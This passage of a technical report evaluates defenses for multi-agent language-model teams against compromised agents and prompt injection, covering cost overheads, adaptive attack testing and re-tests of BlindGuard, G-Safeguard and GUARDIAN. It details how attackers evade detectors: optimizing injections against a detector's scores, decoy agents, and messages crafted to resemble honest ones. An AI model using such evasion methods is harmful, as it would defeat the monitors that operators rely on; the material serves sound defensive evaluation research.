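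Cost doesn't rise in proportion to token count, because model providers usually charge more for output than for input, and a reviewer's tokens are mostly input. If an output token costs four times as much as an input token, the 150% increase in tokens raises the price by 107%. Using a smaller model as the reviewer would make the price increase smaller still.

Pruning can make a defended team appear to use fewer tokens than an undefended one. If the defense cuts three agents' outgoing links after round one and keeps them cut, the team reads 12,600 fewer tokens, a saving of 28%. In a run without an attack, all of this saving comes from honest messages that no agent read. Testers should therefore report the defense's own tokens separately from the team's, as INFA-Guard does by measuring the guard's tokens relative to the team's.

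### Delay, training data and computation

BlindGuard adds very little delay. Miao and colleagues report that three rounds take an average of 0.53 minutes per question without it and 0.56 minutes with it, or about 32 and 34 seconds. Allowing for rounding, the increase is between 4% and 8%. The detector's calculations can't account for much of that. With eight agents and representations of 512 numbers, its largest step takes about two million multiplications, far fewer than a language model needs to process a single token. Encoding the text, or ordinary variation in response times, probably explains most of the difference.

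The way a developer schedules calls to a reviewing model affects the delay but not the token count. If a verdict takes two seconds and the reviewer handles all eight messages of a round at the same time, it adds six seconds over three rounds, or 19% of BlindGuard's undefended time. If it handles them one after another, it adds 48 seconds, or about 150%.

Training data can be recorded once and reused, but recording it can take many tokens. Wang and colleagues recorded 800 discussions to train G-Safeguard against prompt injection. At 45,600 tokens each, that would be about 36 million tokens. Spread over 10,000 later runs, this adds 8% to the tokens used per run, and over 100,000 runs it adds less than 1%. A defender who has to record new discussions for every new attack or backbone model uses these tokens again each time. AcMAS needs roughly 50 attack-free runs for each backbone, which would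 take only about 2 million tokens at the same rate.

### Measured overheads

Few measurements exist for reviewer-based defenses of whole teams. *MAS-Shield* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides one set, for a defense that is designed to avoid reviewing agents that are probably honest. It selects the 30% of agents with the most influence in the communication graph and has three small models judge each one's output. The output goes through if all three pass it; otherwise, a panel of larger models votes.

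This defense added 13.9% to the running time without an attack and 25.6% under attack, compared with 46.7% for a defense based on majority voting. The paper's claim of a reduction of over 70% seems to rest on the first figure, since 13.9% is 70% less than 46.7%. Under attack, the reduction would be about 45%. The figure without an attack is more relevant for a team that is rarely attacked, and a test run only under attack would have overstated the added running time for such a team.

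False alarms also do less harm in this design. If each small model wrongly objects to 5% of honest messages, independently of the others, the panel reviews about 14% of them. That takes time and tokens, but an honest agent is silenced only if the panel is wrong too. It is unclear how often this happens, because the main accuracy results compare an unattacked team without the defense to attacked teams with and without it. On MMLU in a star graph, for example, accuracy was 76.67% without an attack or defense and 73.07% with both. The attack could have caused the 3.6-point drop despite the defense, or the defense could have caused it.

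Published token counts are easier to find for defenses of single agents. These figures from Wen and colleagues are totals for AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini.

| Defense | Tokens (millions) | Multiple of undefended | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 1.0 | 63.54% |
| DRIFT | 2.37 | 2.9 | 58.48% |
| Progent | 2.60 | 3.2 | 63.42% |
| AgentSys | 3.25 | 4.0 | 64.36% |
| CaMeL | 6.09 | 7.4 | 29.97% |

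All four restrict or check what the agent may do with outside content, mostly through extra model calls. AgentSys completes slightly more tasks than the undefended agent, but the difference is less than one of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) reports a much smaller increase in token use for Tool-Guard, which used 1.22 million tokens on the same benchmark without attacks, about 1.45 times the undefended amount. It also reports that Progent was faster than DRIFT, although Progent used more tokens in Wen and colleagues' measurements. The setups may differ, but these results are a reason to measure time and tokens separately.

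None of these multiples applies directly to a team. An eight-agent debate already uses most of its tokens for agents to read one another's messages, so the same reviewer would increase token use by a smaller percentage there than for a single agent with a short task.

### What else the same budget could buy

Evaluations should compare a defense that adds 39% to the bill with other ways of spending that money. Wen and colleagues come close by plotting the quality of each defense against its token use. But their undefended agent gets only its usual 0.82 million tokens, so the plot doesn't show what that agent could do with four times as many.

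One option is to use a defense's tokens to add honest agents instead. In the debate above, a team of $n$ agents uses $600n^2 + 900n$ tokens. The message-by-message reviewer uses 18,000 tokens, which is enough to add a ninth agent but not a tenth. The reviewer that rereads each round uses 68,400 tokens, which is enough to add five agents and would reduce the three attackers' share of the team from 38% to 23%.

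Agents that vote without discussion use far fewer tokens, at 500 each, so the 18,000 tokens would be enough for 36 of them. Since they don't read each other's messages, a compromised agent couldn't persuade the others of anything. The extra agents may still help less than expected, because copies of the same backbone model tend to make the same mistakes, and 36 votes may carry little more information than a handful. The attacker may also get in through something that all agents share, such as a document store, in which case new agents are compromised as soon as they join. The comparison is fair only if the tester applies the same attack to the larger team.

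A 39% budget increase could also pay for a stronger backbone model, one that costs 39% more per token. This could raise accuracy in every run, attacked or not, which a detector can't do, but it may not make the team harder to mislead. In the G-Safeguard experiments, DeepSeek-V3 agents started with slightly fewer errors than GPT-4o agents but ended up with many more under attack.

An embedding detector uses no language-model tokens, so dropping one would free little money to spend on something else. The natural comparison is a defense that prunes the same number of agents at random. Miao and colleagues didn't run one, but some of their baselines are close to this. One of them, the general-purpose method PREM, had to flag three agents, as BlindGuard did, and ranked agents little better than chance in three of the four graphs for prompt injection on CSQA.

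| Graph | PREM's AUC | ASR, no defense | ASR, PREM | ASR, BlindGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 50.67% | 42.33% | 29.33% | 23.67% |
| Tree | 50.67% | 33.00% | 22.67% | 24.00% |
| Random | 52.44% | 42.00% | 34.67% | 30.00% |
| Star | 56.89% | 50.33% | 34.33% | 22.00% |

In the chain, a detector with no apparent skill achieved about 70% of BlindGuard's reduction, and in the tree it did slightly better than BlindGuard. BlindGuard has a large advantage only in the star graph. Cutting links probably helps whichever agents they belong to, because agents that read fewer messages stay closer to their own first answers, and most of those were right. Random pruning takes almost no effort to test, and running it on both attacked and clean teams would separate the benefit of finding the compromised agents from the benefit of less discussion.

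## Testing against attackers who know the defense

Suppose a detector catches 95% of compromised agents in a test where all of them follow the same published prompt. An attacker who learns about the detector can write other prompts, try them on a copy of the team and keep one that the detector misses. The team's owner can infer little from the 95% about such an attack, because the tester never searched for prompts that evade the detector.

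Put formally, a static test measures an average, while a claim of robustness is about a maximum. Let $A$ be the attacks in the test and $B$ all the attacks that the attacker could carry out. Then

$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\mathrm{ASR}(a) \;\le\; \max_{b \in B}\mathrm{ASR}(b),$$

and the gap can be anything from zero to almost 100 points. An adaptive test searches $B$ for a strong attack. Each attack it finds is a lower bound on the maximum, so the search can show that a defense is weak. It can't prove that a defense is strong, because a better search might find a better attack.

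### What happened with image classifiers

Researchers ran into this problem earlier with image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has modified so that the classifier mislabels it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defenses that had appeared at leading conferences. Adding a detector didn't solve the problem, since an attacker could optimize one image to fool both the classifier and the detector. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten such detectors.

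Training on adversarial examples generated in advance didn't help much. Training made models meaningfully more robust only when it generated new attacks against the current model at every step, and only against the kinds of attack used in training. G-Safeguard is trained on a fixed attacker prompt and BlindGuard on random noise, so neither is trained against attacks aimed at the detector.

Attacks on text are harder to automate than attacks on images. A short program can attack an image classifier by following its gradient, the direction in which small changes to the image increase the error fastest. Words can't be changed by such small amounts. GCG, a widely used program that adapts the idea to text, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to optimize a string of only 20 tokens. People still find attacks that such programs miss. If a defense survives one off-the-shelf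 program, the program may have been too weak.

### Results for single models and agents

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported attacks on 12 defenses against jailbreaks (a user getting a model to break its own rules) and prompt injection. Most of the papers introducing these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks, which were adapted to each defense, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

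| Defense | Method | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark or repeat the trusted text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Train the model to ignore injected instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Classify text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| MELON | Run the agent twice and compare its tool calls | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defense |

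AgentDojo's static attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two defenses in the first row, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The four classifiers are the defenses most similar to the detectors in this report. Many of the injections that got past them read like ordinary office instructions, so a classifier could not have flagged them without also raising many more false alarms.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with over 500 human participants. On a subset of the scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time. The comparison favors the humans, since hundreds of people can try more ideas than one program, but it shows that the automated search missed some attacks that work.

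*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defenses on 100 cases from InjecAgent. The attacker could change only the outside content the agent reads, but had full access to the agent's model and the defense. More than 50% of the attacks optimized against each defense succeeded.

One comparison in this study shows how testing with a strong but non-adaptive attack can make a defense look more effective than it is. A perplexity filter blocks text that a language model finds improbable, such as the gibberish that GCG tends to produce. The filter caught 65% of attacks containing strings that GCG had optimized against the undefended agent, but only 1% of those with strings optimized to evade the filter too. On an agent running the small model Vicuna-7B, the attack success rate was 24% with the first kind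 of string and 76% with the second.

Static tests are also a poor measure of a defense when the attacks rarely succeed without it, because the defense has little to prevent. Against an agent running Llama 3 8B, the original attacks succeeded only 9% of the time with no defense, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time with the defenses on.

*Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li from the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning, has one language model attack another over 15 rounds. The attacker sees the defender's earlier responses and changes its approach, while the defender treats every round as a new conversation. Across 21 scenarios, the attack success rate was 0–1% in the first round and 8.3–19.0% over all 15 rounds.

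These two rates don't show how much of the increase came from adapting. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who learned nothing would still succeed at least once in 15 attempts 14% of the time. To isolate the value of feedback, a tester would give another attacker the same number of attempts but hide the defender's responses.

The averages also hide large differences. Attacks succeeded less often overall against Claude Opus 4.6 than against GPT-5.4 (8.3% vs. 11.1%), but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Claude and 7% against GPT-5.4. If an attacker can choose the scenario, the 60% rate matters more than the average.

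All this evidence comes from single models and agents. A detector for a team has the advantage of comparing several messages, but the attacker may control several of them. The results therefore don't establish that G-Safeguard or BlindGuard would fail against an adaptive attacker, though they make it hard to accept a claim of robustness based only on a static test.

### Describing the attacker

An adaptive test starts with a written description of what the attacker knows, sees, controls and wants. The description for the eight-agent team might look like this.

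| | Example |
|---|---|
| Knows | The detector's design and text encoder, but not its trained weights |
| Sees | Which agents the defense prunes after each round |
| Controls | The system prompts of agents 6, 7 and 8 |
| Wants | The team's final answer to be C |

Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can see the target's weights and gradients, those who can see its scores or probabilities, and those who can see only its final output. Knowing the defense's design can also help an attacker succeed. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and treats a tool call that appears in both runs as a sign of injection. An attacker who didn't know this succeeded 76% of the time. Given the paper and the implementation, the attacker found instructions that took effect only in the run with the user's actual request, and success rose to 95%.

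Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows a defense's design, because designs leak and most academic defenses are public from the start. A test against an attacker who knows less can still be useful if its description makes that limit clear.

### Naming the assumption and requiring harm

Every detector relies on some difference between compromised and honest agents. In an adaptive test, the tester tries to remove that difference, so they have to identify it first.

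| Defense | Assumption | What the test should vary |
|---|---|---|
| BlindGuard | A compromised agent's message differs from the team's average | How closely the message follows the team's topic and style |
| G-Safeguard | New attacks resemble the labeled ones | Wording and tone, with the same goal |
| AcMAS | A compromised agent's activations differ from the stored prototype | Prompts that leave the activations near normal |
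| Confidence scores | Models write misleading text with less confidence | False claims that the model states confidently |
| A reviewing model | The reviewer recognizes bad arguments | Arguments aimed at the reviewer |

The last assumption has failed in a related setting. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a commercial model on Alibaba Cloud that grades other models' answers. Standard attacks had little effect on its grades, but optimized ones raised them substantially.

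An agent can evade any detector by behaving honestly, so an attack counts only if it still does harm. Zhan and colleagues build both requirements into the search by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{detect}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}$ is low when the agent carries out the attacker's instruction, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{detect}}$ is low when the detector accepts the text, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. With this method, the detection rate of a classifier trained to spot injections fell from 61% to 1% on the Vicuna agent, while the attacks kept working.

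The final measure should also combine the two. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, use

$$\mathrm{eASR} = \mathrm{ASR}\times(1-\mathrm{TPR}),$$

where TPR is the share of attacks that the detector catches. They first set each detector's threshold so that it flags 5% of harmless prompts, and then attack it. Against HiddenDetect, a detector that reads a model's internal activations, the combined rate reached 78% on Llama 2 and 90% on Vicuna. Their own detector, MTK, still caught 85% of the adaptive attacks designed for it.

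Multiplying the harm rate by the evasion rate can be misleading if harm and evasion are related. Suppose 50 of 100 attacks do harm and 50 evade the detector. The product is 25%, but the true share of attacks that do both could be anywhere from zero, if only the harmless attacks evade, to 50%, if only the harmful ones do. Counting the attacks that do both avoids the problem.

For a team with a detect-and-prune defense, the most useful measure is the share of runs in which the team chooses C with the defense on. An attacker may win despite being flagged, for instance if the flag comes after agents 4 and 5 have changed their answers. When flags also alert a person, it is worth separately reporting how often the attacker avoids being flagged.

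### Feedback and the number of attempts

In most automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes several candidate attacks, runs them, scores the results and uses the best ones to propose the next candidates. When Nasr and colleagues attacked detectors, they gave the search the detector's confidence score as well as its verdict, so a candidate that came close to passing could guide the next attempt. A tester who gives the search only "flagged" or "not flagged" is simulating a weaker attacker and should say so.

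The number of attempts an attacker gets matters as much as the feedback. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. For $p = 1\%$, the chances are:

| Attempts | 1 | 15 | 50 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one success | 1% | 14% | 39% | 87% | 99% |

A defense that fails in 1% of single attempts has an 87% chance of failing at least once against an attacker who can try 200 times. The owner can't judge the risk from a reported "1% attack success" without knowing how many attempts that figure covers.

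Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time on one question in ten and never on the others. The average success rate is still 1%, but after 200 attempts on every question the attacker has won on only 10% of the questions. Feedback can instead help the attacker win on more questions, since later attempts can be better than earlier ones. The tester should run the full budget of attempts on each question and plot the share of questions lost against the number of attempts, instead of extrapolating from one attempt.

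It is also worth asking whether a real attacker would get that many attempts. Suppose each attempt succeeds unnoticed with probability $s$ and triggers a flag with probability $d$, and the owner shuts the attacker out at the first flag. The attacker then wins with probability

$$\frac{s}{s+d}.$$

With $s = 1\%$ and $d = 50\%$, that is about 2%, however patient the attacker is. This protection depends on the owner acting on every flag, which is unattractive when attacks are rare and most flags are false. It also disappears if the attacker can practice on a copy of the team, where flags have no consequences.

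### Checking the attack and deciding when to stop

A low success rate for an adapted attack is weak evidence that the defense works unless the same attack succeeds against the undefended team. The original attack's success rate against the undefended team can't be used instead, because making a message less conspicuous can also make it less persuasive.

The search for attacks also needs to be checked. One option is to run it first against a defense with a known weakness, such as a detector that looks only for certain words. If the search can't beat that detector, its failure against the real defense is little evidence that the defense works.

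Trying many attacks can make a defense look weaker than it is, because some attacks will appear to work by luck. Suppose a team without an attacker gets 10% of questions wrong, and a tester tries 50 attack prompts that have no effect, each on 20 questions. There is an 89% chance that at least one prompt will coincide with five or more wrong answers, an apparent success rate of at least 25%. The tester should rerun the best attacks on new questions, with attack-free runs for comparison.

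No fixed number of attempts is enough for every defense. A reasonable rule is to double the number of attempts until doubling it finds nothing new, and then to change the method of attack, since a search can also stall because of the method's limits. Jain and colleagues found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks with three attacking models combined as with the best one alone. The designers of a defense should also spend some time trying to break it by hand, as Nasr and colleagues recommend, because the designers probably know its weak points best.

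Even after 200 independent attacks fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker with another 200 attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. Evaluators should therefore report that no attack succeeded within a stated budget, not that the defense is robust.

### BlindGuard's reworded prompt

Miao and colleagues tested BlindGuard against an adaptive attack. They gave the compromised agents the correct answer and told them to imitate the reasoning behind it while arguing for the wrong one. BlindGuard assumes that compromised agents' messages differ from those of honest agents, and this attack should make them more similar. The table compares the results with those for the ordinary CSQA prompt. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of agents misbehaving after three rounds.

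| Graph | AUC, ordinary | AUC, reworded | ASR without defense, ordinary | ASR with BlindGuard, ordinary | ASR with BlindGuard, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 80.00% | 76.94% | 42.33% | 23.67% | 21.36% |
| Tree | 74.67% | 76.00% | 33.00% | 24.00% | 27.67% |
| Star | 85.78% | 83.56% | 50.33% | 22.00% | 20.67% |
| Random | 75.11% | 77.77% | 42.00% | 30.00% | 21.33% |
| Mean | 78.9% | 78.6% | 41.9% | 24.9% | 22.8% |

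The mean AUC barely changes, and it rises in two of the four graphs. Miao and colleagues conclude that BlindGuard can isolate compromised agents even when their embeddings are close to those of honest agents, but they don't report how close the embeddings were. If the new prompt left the messages about as unusual as before, the AUC would be expected to stay the same, and the test would not show whether BlindGuard works when the embeddings are close.

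The table omits the attack success rate for the reworded prompt without a defense. With G-Safeguard, which caught nearly every attacker using the ordinary prompt, about 19% of agents still gave wrong answers, which is probably close to the rate of ordinary mistakes. BlindGuard's rates under the reworded prompt are only about two percentage points higher in the chain, star and random graphs. Without the undefended rate, we can't tell whether BlindGuard removed almost all of the damage, which would be a better result than it achieved against the ordinary prompt, or the reworded prompt did little damage to begin with. The second explanation is quite plausible, since an agent that imitates the reasoning for the correct answer may help the others find it.

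BlindGuard's sample may also be small, since almost all of its published AUCs are multiples of 1/225, which would fit 15 runs with 15 pairs of agents each. If the AUC's standard deviation between runs is 25 points, the 95% interval for one graph is about plus or minus 14 points, so a real drop could go undetected.

This was also a single rewording, and the paper describes no feedback from the detector or search for a better version. It is better described as a static attack by someone who has read about the defense. A stronger test would start from this prompt, check that it misleads an undefended team, and then have a program revise it, using BlindGuard's suspicion scores, to make the team's final answer wrong.

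### BlindGuard's decoy test

In a second test, the compromised agents collude. One draws the detector's attention by adding something unrelated to the question to its message, while the others argue for the wrong answer less conspicuously. This time Miao and colleagues do report results without the defense, and the attack is weaker than the ordinary one. After three rounds, an average of 31.5% of agents misbehave across the four graphs, compared with 41.9% under the ordinary attack. If about 19% reflects ordinary mistakes, adding the decoy cut the damage roughly in half.

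| Graph | No defense | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 31.8% | 20.0% | 19.3% |
| Star | 35.7% | 20.0% | 17.3% |
| Random | 30.8% | 19.7% | 17.6% |

BlindGuard clearly reduces the damage from this attack. Its advantage over G-Safeguard is much less certain, because the gap is only one to three percentage points, or at most about eight answers out of 300. Miao and colleagues say that BlindGuard also has the higher AUC, but their table for this test contains only attack success rates.

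The decoy is also poorly suited to attacking this defense. If the test uses the same settings as the main experiments, three agents are compromised and BlindGuard flags three. The decoy is itself compromised, so flagging it is correct and leaves two flags for the other two attackers. A decoy helps the attacker only when it keeps another attacker from being flagged. That could happen if the team has four attackers and BlindGuard still flags only three agents, or if the attackers provoke an honest agent, such as agent 5 in the running example, into writing something unusual. It could also happen if the defense rescales scores within each run and flags agents above a threshold, because one extreme message might make the remaining attackers look normal by comparison.

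Miao and colleagues acknowledge that BlindGuard's margin may be too small to catch attacks crafted to stay close to normal messages, and they leave defenses against such attacks to future work. In one of their failure cases, a compromised agent discussing a question about homework stays on topic but adds plausible caveats that lead toward the wrong answer. Its message can remain so similar to the others that BlindGuard doesn't flag it.

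### The case for static tests

Adaptive tests can overstate a real attacker's abilities. The detector usually reads an agent's message, while the attacker may control only a web page that the agent has read. The agent's backbone model summarizes or rephrases the page, so the attacker can't easily tune the embedding that the detector uses.

Experiments by Zhan and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing outside content before the agent reads it, one of the eight defenses they tested, makes attacks harder but doesn't prevent them. On the Llama agent, attack strings optimized without regard to the paraphrasing succeeded 8% of the time, while strings optimized to survive it succeeded 54% of the time. However, the attacker had full access to the paraphrasing model, which someone who only controls a web page would not normally have.

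An attacker's control also seems to weaken over several steps. In the data-theft cases, the agent first has to retrieve private data and then send it to the attacker. On the Vicuna agent, adaptive attacks raised average success in the first step from 48% to 90%, but only from 64% to 75% in the second step, among cases that passed the first. The strings were optimized only for the first step, so a better attack might raise success in the second step further. But an instruction that has to pass through several agents probably faces a similar difficulty. Attackers who control an agent's system prompt can specify its style and arguments directly, so this reasoning doesn't support a defense meant to stop them.

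Unlike adaptive tests, a varied static test measures how well a defense handles attacks and faults that don't adapt to it. Many attackers will reuse a published prompt instead of studying the team's detector, and Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful for blocking such unsophisticated attacks. Faults can also occur without an attacker, as when a misconfigured tool or a corrupted document makes an agent repeat false claims.

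A fixed set of attacks is also better for comparing defenses, because adaptive attacks, and the skill that goes into them, vary from one defense to the next. If 60% of attacks succeed against one defense and 80% against another, the second may have faced a more inventive attacker. Nasr and colleagues caution that their own results aren't necessarily comparable across defenses, in their case because they followed each original paper's evaluation procedure. Fixed attacks also let developers check quickly whether a new version of a defense is worse than the previous one.

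A paper that reports only results on fixed inputs can still be sound if it claims no more than those results support. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) test detectors that learn what a model's activations look like on safe text and flag anything unusual. They use harmful requests, toxic language and jailbreaks from existing benchmarks, and explicitly don't recommend the detectors as standalone replacements for supervised ones. On Llama 3 8B, one version has an AUC of 93.7% but catches only 45.7% of unsafe inputs when it flags 5% of safe ones, so it misses more than half of them even without an attacker who adapts.

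## When malicious messages resemble honest ones

At ICML in 2026, Zhang and colleagues presented the most direct re-test of a published team defense. They ran G-Safeguard and GUARDIAN against compromised agents whose messages are meant to look honest. GUARDIAN, an unsupervised defense from 2025, models the discussion as a graph that changes from round to round. It trains a network to compress and rebuild that graph, and flags as suspicious the agents and links that the network rebuilds poorly.

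Zhang and colleagues suspected that detectors scored well because the test attacks were easy to spot. In the usual tests, attackers write forceful, one-sided arguments while honest agents write short messages about the task. A detector can learn that difference without learning much about attacks in general. The researchers were also proposing a competing defense, the confidence filter, so they had some interest in older defenses performing poorly.

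### The region a detector accepts

The paper's theoretical argument concerns any detector that scores embeddings. In its notation, a high score means honest, and the detector flags a message when the score $s$ falls below zero. Suppose the score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between embeddings, and every honest embedding scores at least $\gamma$. For a new message $h$ and any honest message $z$,

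$$s(h) \;\ge\; s(z) - L\lVert h-z\rVert \;\ge\; \gamma - L\lVert h-z\rVert .$$

The right-hand side is zero or more whenever the distance is at most $\gamma/L$, so the detector accepts any message whose embedding is within $\gamma/L$ of an honest one, regardless of its content.

With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $L = 2$, that radius is 0.25. A malicious message at a distance of 0.2 from an honest one scores at least $0.5 - 2 \times 0.2 = 0.1$, so it gets through. At a distance of 0.3, the lower bound on its score is −0.1, so the detector may or may not flag it.

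The result is correct, but it doesn't show how large the region is for a real detector. Zhang and colleagues argue that training on obvious attacks makes the region large. When the two groups are far apart, training can reach a low error without a tight boundary around the honest messages, and can leave them a large margin $\gamma$. This is plausible, but the margin alone doesn't determine the radius. Multiplying every score by ten gives $\gamma = 5$ and $L = 20$, and the radius is still 0.25. The paper reports neither $\gamma$ nor $L$ for G-Safeguard or GUARDIAN.

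The theorem also assumes that the detector never flags an honest message, but real detectors do. A weaker version still holds because the same inequality applies around any single honest message that scores $\gamma$, so an attacker needs only one such message to imitate.

The larger open question is whether the region contains harmful messages. An exact copy of an honest argument for B is at distance zero and helps the team. But honest agents sometimes argue for C by mistake, and honest teams do talk themselves into wrong answers, so the region probably contains harmful messages too. Whether they persuade often enough to matter has to be tested, and the low conversion rates in MADBench are a reason for doubt. Liu and colleagues suggest that more carefully designed arguments might convert more honest agents, but did not test this.

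### How close the messages came

Zhang and colleagues built three attacks that each change a different property of the conversation. In Slow Drift, the attacker's position moves gradually, so no message differs sharply from the previous one. In Benign Wrapper, most of the attacker's message is honest. Chaos Seeding increases disagreement among the honest agents, so their messages vary more and an outlier is harder to recognize.

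The paper defines these attacks as searches for the most damaging message within a set distance of the honest ones. But its appendix shows a fixed instruction to the attacking model, and the paper reports no distance limits or search procedure. An actual search might find stronger attacks than the ones tested.

The researchers measured the cosine distance between the messages' embeddings, which is 0 when two embeddings point the same way and 1 when they are unrelated.

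| Average distance between | Obvious | Slow Drift | Benign Wrapper | Chaos Seeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An honest agent and an attacker | 0.236 | 0.176 | 0.156 | 0.205 |
| Two honest agents who agree | 0.114 | 0.107 | 0.106 | 0.109 |
| Two honest agents who disagree | 0.198 | 0.152 | 0.162 | 0.239 |

Under Benign Wrapper, an attacker's message is on average slightly closer to an honest message than the messages of two disagreeing honest agents are to each other. A tighter threshold would therefore flag honest dissent along with the attack. In the eight-agent example, it would cut off agent 5, the only one arguing for D, at least as readily as agents 6 to 8. Under Chaos Seeding, the attacker's messages stay fairly far from honest ones, but those of honest dissenters move even farther away, so a tighter threshold would have the same effect. Slow Drift leaves a small gap between the attack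 and honest dissent that a detector could in principle use.

These averages don't show that any message lies inside the region the theorem describes. The theorem uses straight-line distance to the nearest honest message, while the table averages cosine distance over all pairs. For embeddings of length one, the radius of 0.25 in the worked example corresponds to a cosine distance of only $0.25^2/2 \approx 0.03$, far below every figure in the table.

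Detection did get much worse, though. Scoring agents by how unusual their embeddings were gave an AUC of 94% in round one under the obvious attack. The average AUC over the three new attacks was about 60% in round one and fell to 50%, no better than guessing, by round three.

Xu and colleagues, also at ICML 2026, got a much better result for G-Safeguard in a similar experiment. Their injected messages copy the format and style of harmless ones and differ only in intent and in the false information they carry. When the agents wrote in synchronized rounds, G-Safeguard's AUC was 94% on CSQA and 92% on GSM8K. But on CSQA it flagged 82% of the compromised agents and 20% of the honest ones, and the results varied a great deal between runs. When agents worked at their own pace, the AUC fell to 71% on CSQA and 67% on GSM8K.

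The two results may be compatible. Copying someone's style may not bring a message's embedding close to theirs if the message still argues for a different answer, and Xu and colleagues report no distances. A supervised detector can also use differences that an average distance hides. If every attacker's embedding were shifted slightly in the same direction, the distances would barely change, but a classifier with labeled examples could learn that direction. Zhang and colleagues don't state which attacks were in G-Safeguard's training data, and they report no version trained on the new attacks. Testing such a version would show whether the messages are indistinguishable from honest ones or only new to the detector.

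### What happened to the team's answers

The most complete results are for MMLU with Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the accuracy of the majority vote, with the change from the undefended team in parentheses.

| Attack | No defense | G-Safeguard | GUARDIAN | Confidence filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 68.0% (+3.0) | 67.0% (+2.0) | 68.0% (+3.0) |
| Obvious | 21.4% | 42.4% (+21.0) | 34.2% (+12.8) | 62.4% (+41.0) |
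| Slow Drift | 36.6% | 43.4% (+6.8) | 32.6% (−4.0) | 62.8% (+26.2) |
| Benign Wrapper | 39.6% | 30.2% (−9.4) | 30.2% (−9.4) | 48.6% (+9.0) |
| Chaos Seeding | 40.2% | 44.2% (+4.0) | 35.0% (−5.2) | 46.8% (+6.6) |

Both older defenses help against the obvious attack but make things worse under Benign Wrapper, presumably because they silence honest agents and leave the attackers connected. The other changes are less certain. The paper gives no error intervals or question counts, but the percentages under attack are consistent with 500 answers each. If so, a difference between two defenses has an error interval of about plus or minus 6 points, and GUARDIAN's losses under Slow Drift and Chaos Seeding and G-Safeguard's gain under Chaos Seeding may be due to chance.

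The new attacks also do less harm when there is no defense. They lower the team's score by 25 to 28 points, compared with 43.6 for the obvious attack, so a defense has less damage to undo. This explains only part of the decline, because G-Safeguard also recovers a smaller share of the loss, 24% under Slow Drift and 16% under Chaos Seeding, compared with 48% under the obvious attack.

With G-Safeguard running, the obvious attack leaves the team at 42.4%, Slow Drift at 43.4% and Chaos Seeding at 44.2%. An attacker who only wants wrong answers would gain nothing by switching from the obvious attack to either of the other two. Of the three subtler attacks, only Benign Wrapper, at 30.2%, clearly beats the obvious one against this defense. Subtler messages would help the attacker more if flags also alerted a person.

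How well the defenses work also depends on the task and the backbone model. The next table shows accuracy averaged over the three new attacks. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning problems.

| Model and task | No defense | G-Safeguard | GUARDIAN | Confidence filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 38.8% | 39.3% | 32.6% | 52.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 58.6% | 66.7% | 46.2% | 77.7% |
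| Llama 3.1 8B, BBH | 38.3% | 23.3% | 20.2% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 68.1% | 66.9% | 64.9% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 80.6% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, BBH | 80.0% | 82.8% | 80.3% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, MMLU | 64.5% | 64.8% | 61.0% | 71.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, GSM8K | 84.0% | 86.8% | 82.4% | 89.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, BBH | 58.7% | 58.3% | 57.7% | 70.0% |

Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that near-honest attacks "break embedding-based defenses" fits Llama on BBH, where G-Safeguard lowers accuracy by 15 points and GUARDIAN by 18, but not Qwen3-4B on GSM8K. There the attacks lower undefended accuracy from 91.2% to 80.6%, and G-Safeguard brings it back to 89.3%, nearly as high as the confidence filter does. G-Safeguard is at least slightly better than no defense in six of the nine rows, and GUARDIAN in only two.

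The re-test has no random-pruning baseline, so good results on GSM8K don't necessarily mean that G-Safeguard found the attackers. It also reports the obvious attack only for Llama on MMLU, so in the other eight rows readers can't tell how much of its benefit each defense lost because the messages looked honest.

### Filtering by confidence

The confidence filter starts from the model's uncertainty about each token. If the candidates for the next token have probabilities $p_v$, the uncertainty is the entropy

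$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v .$$

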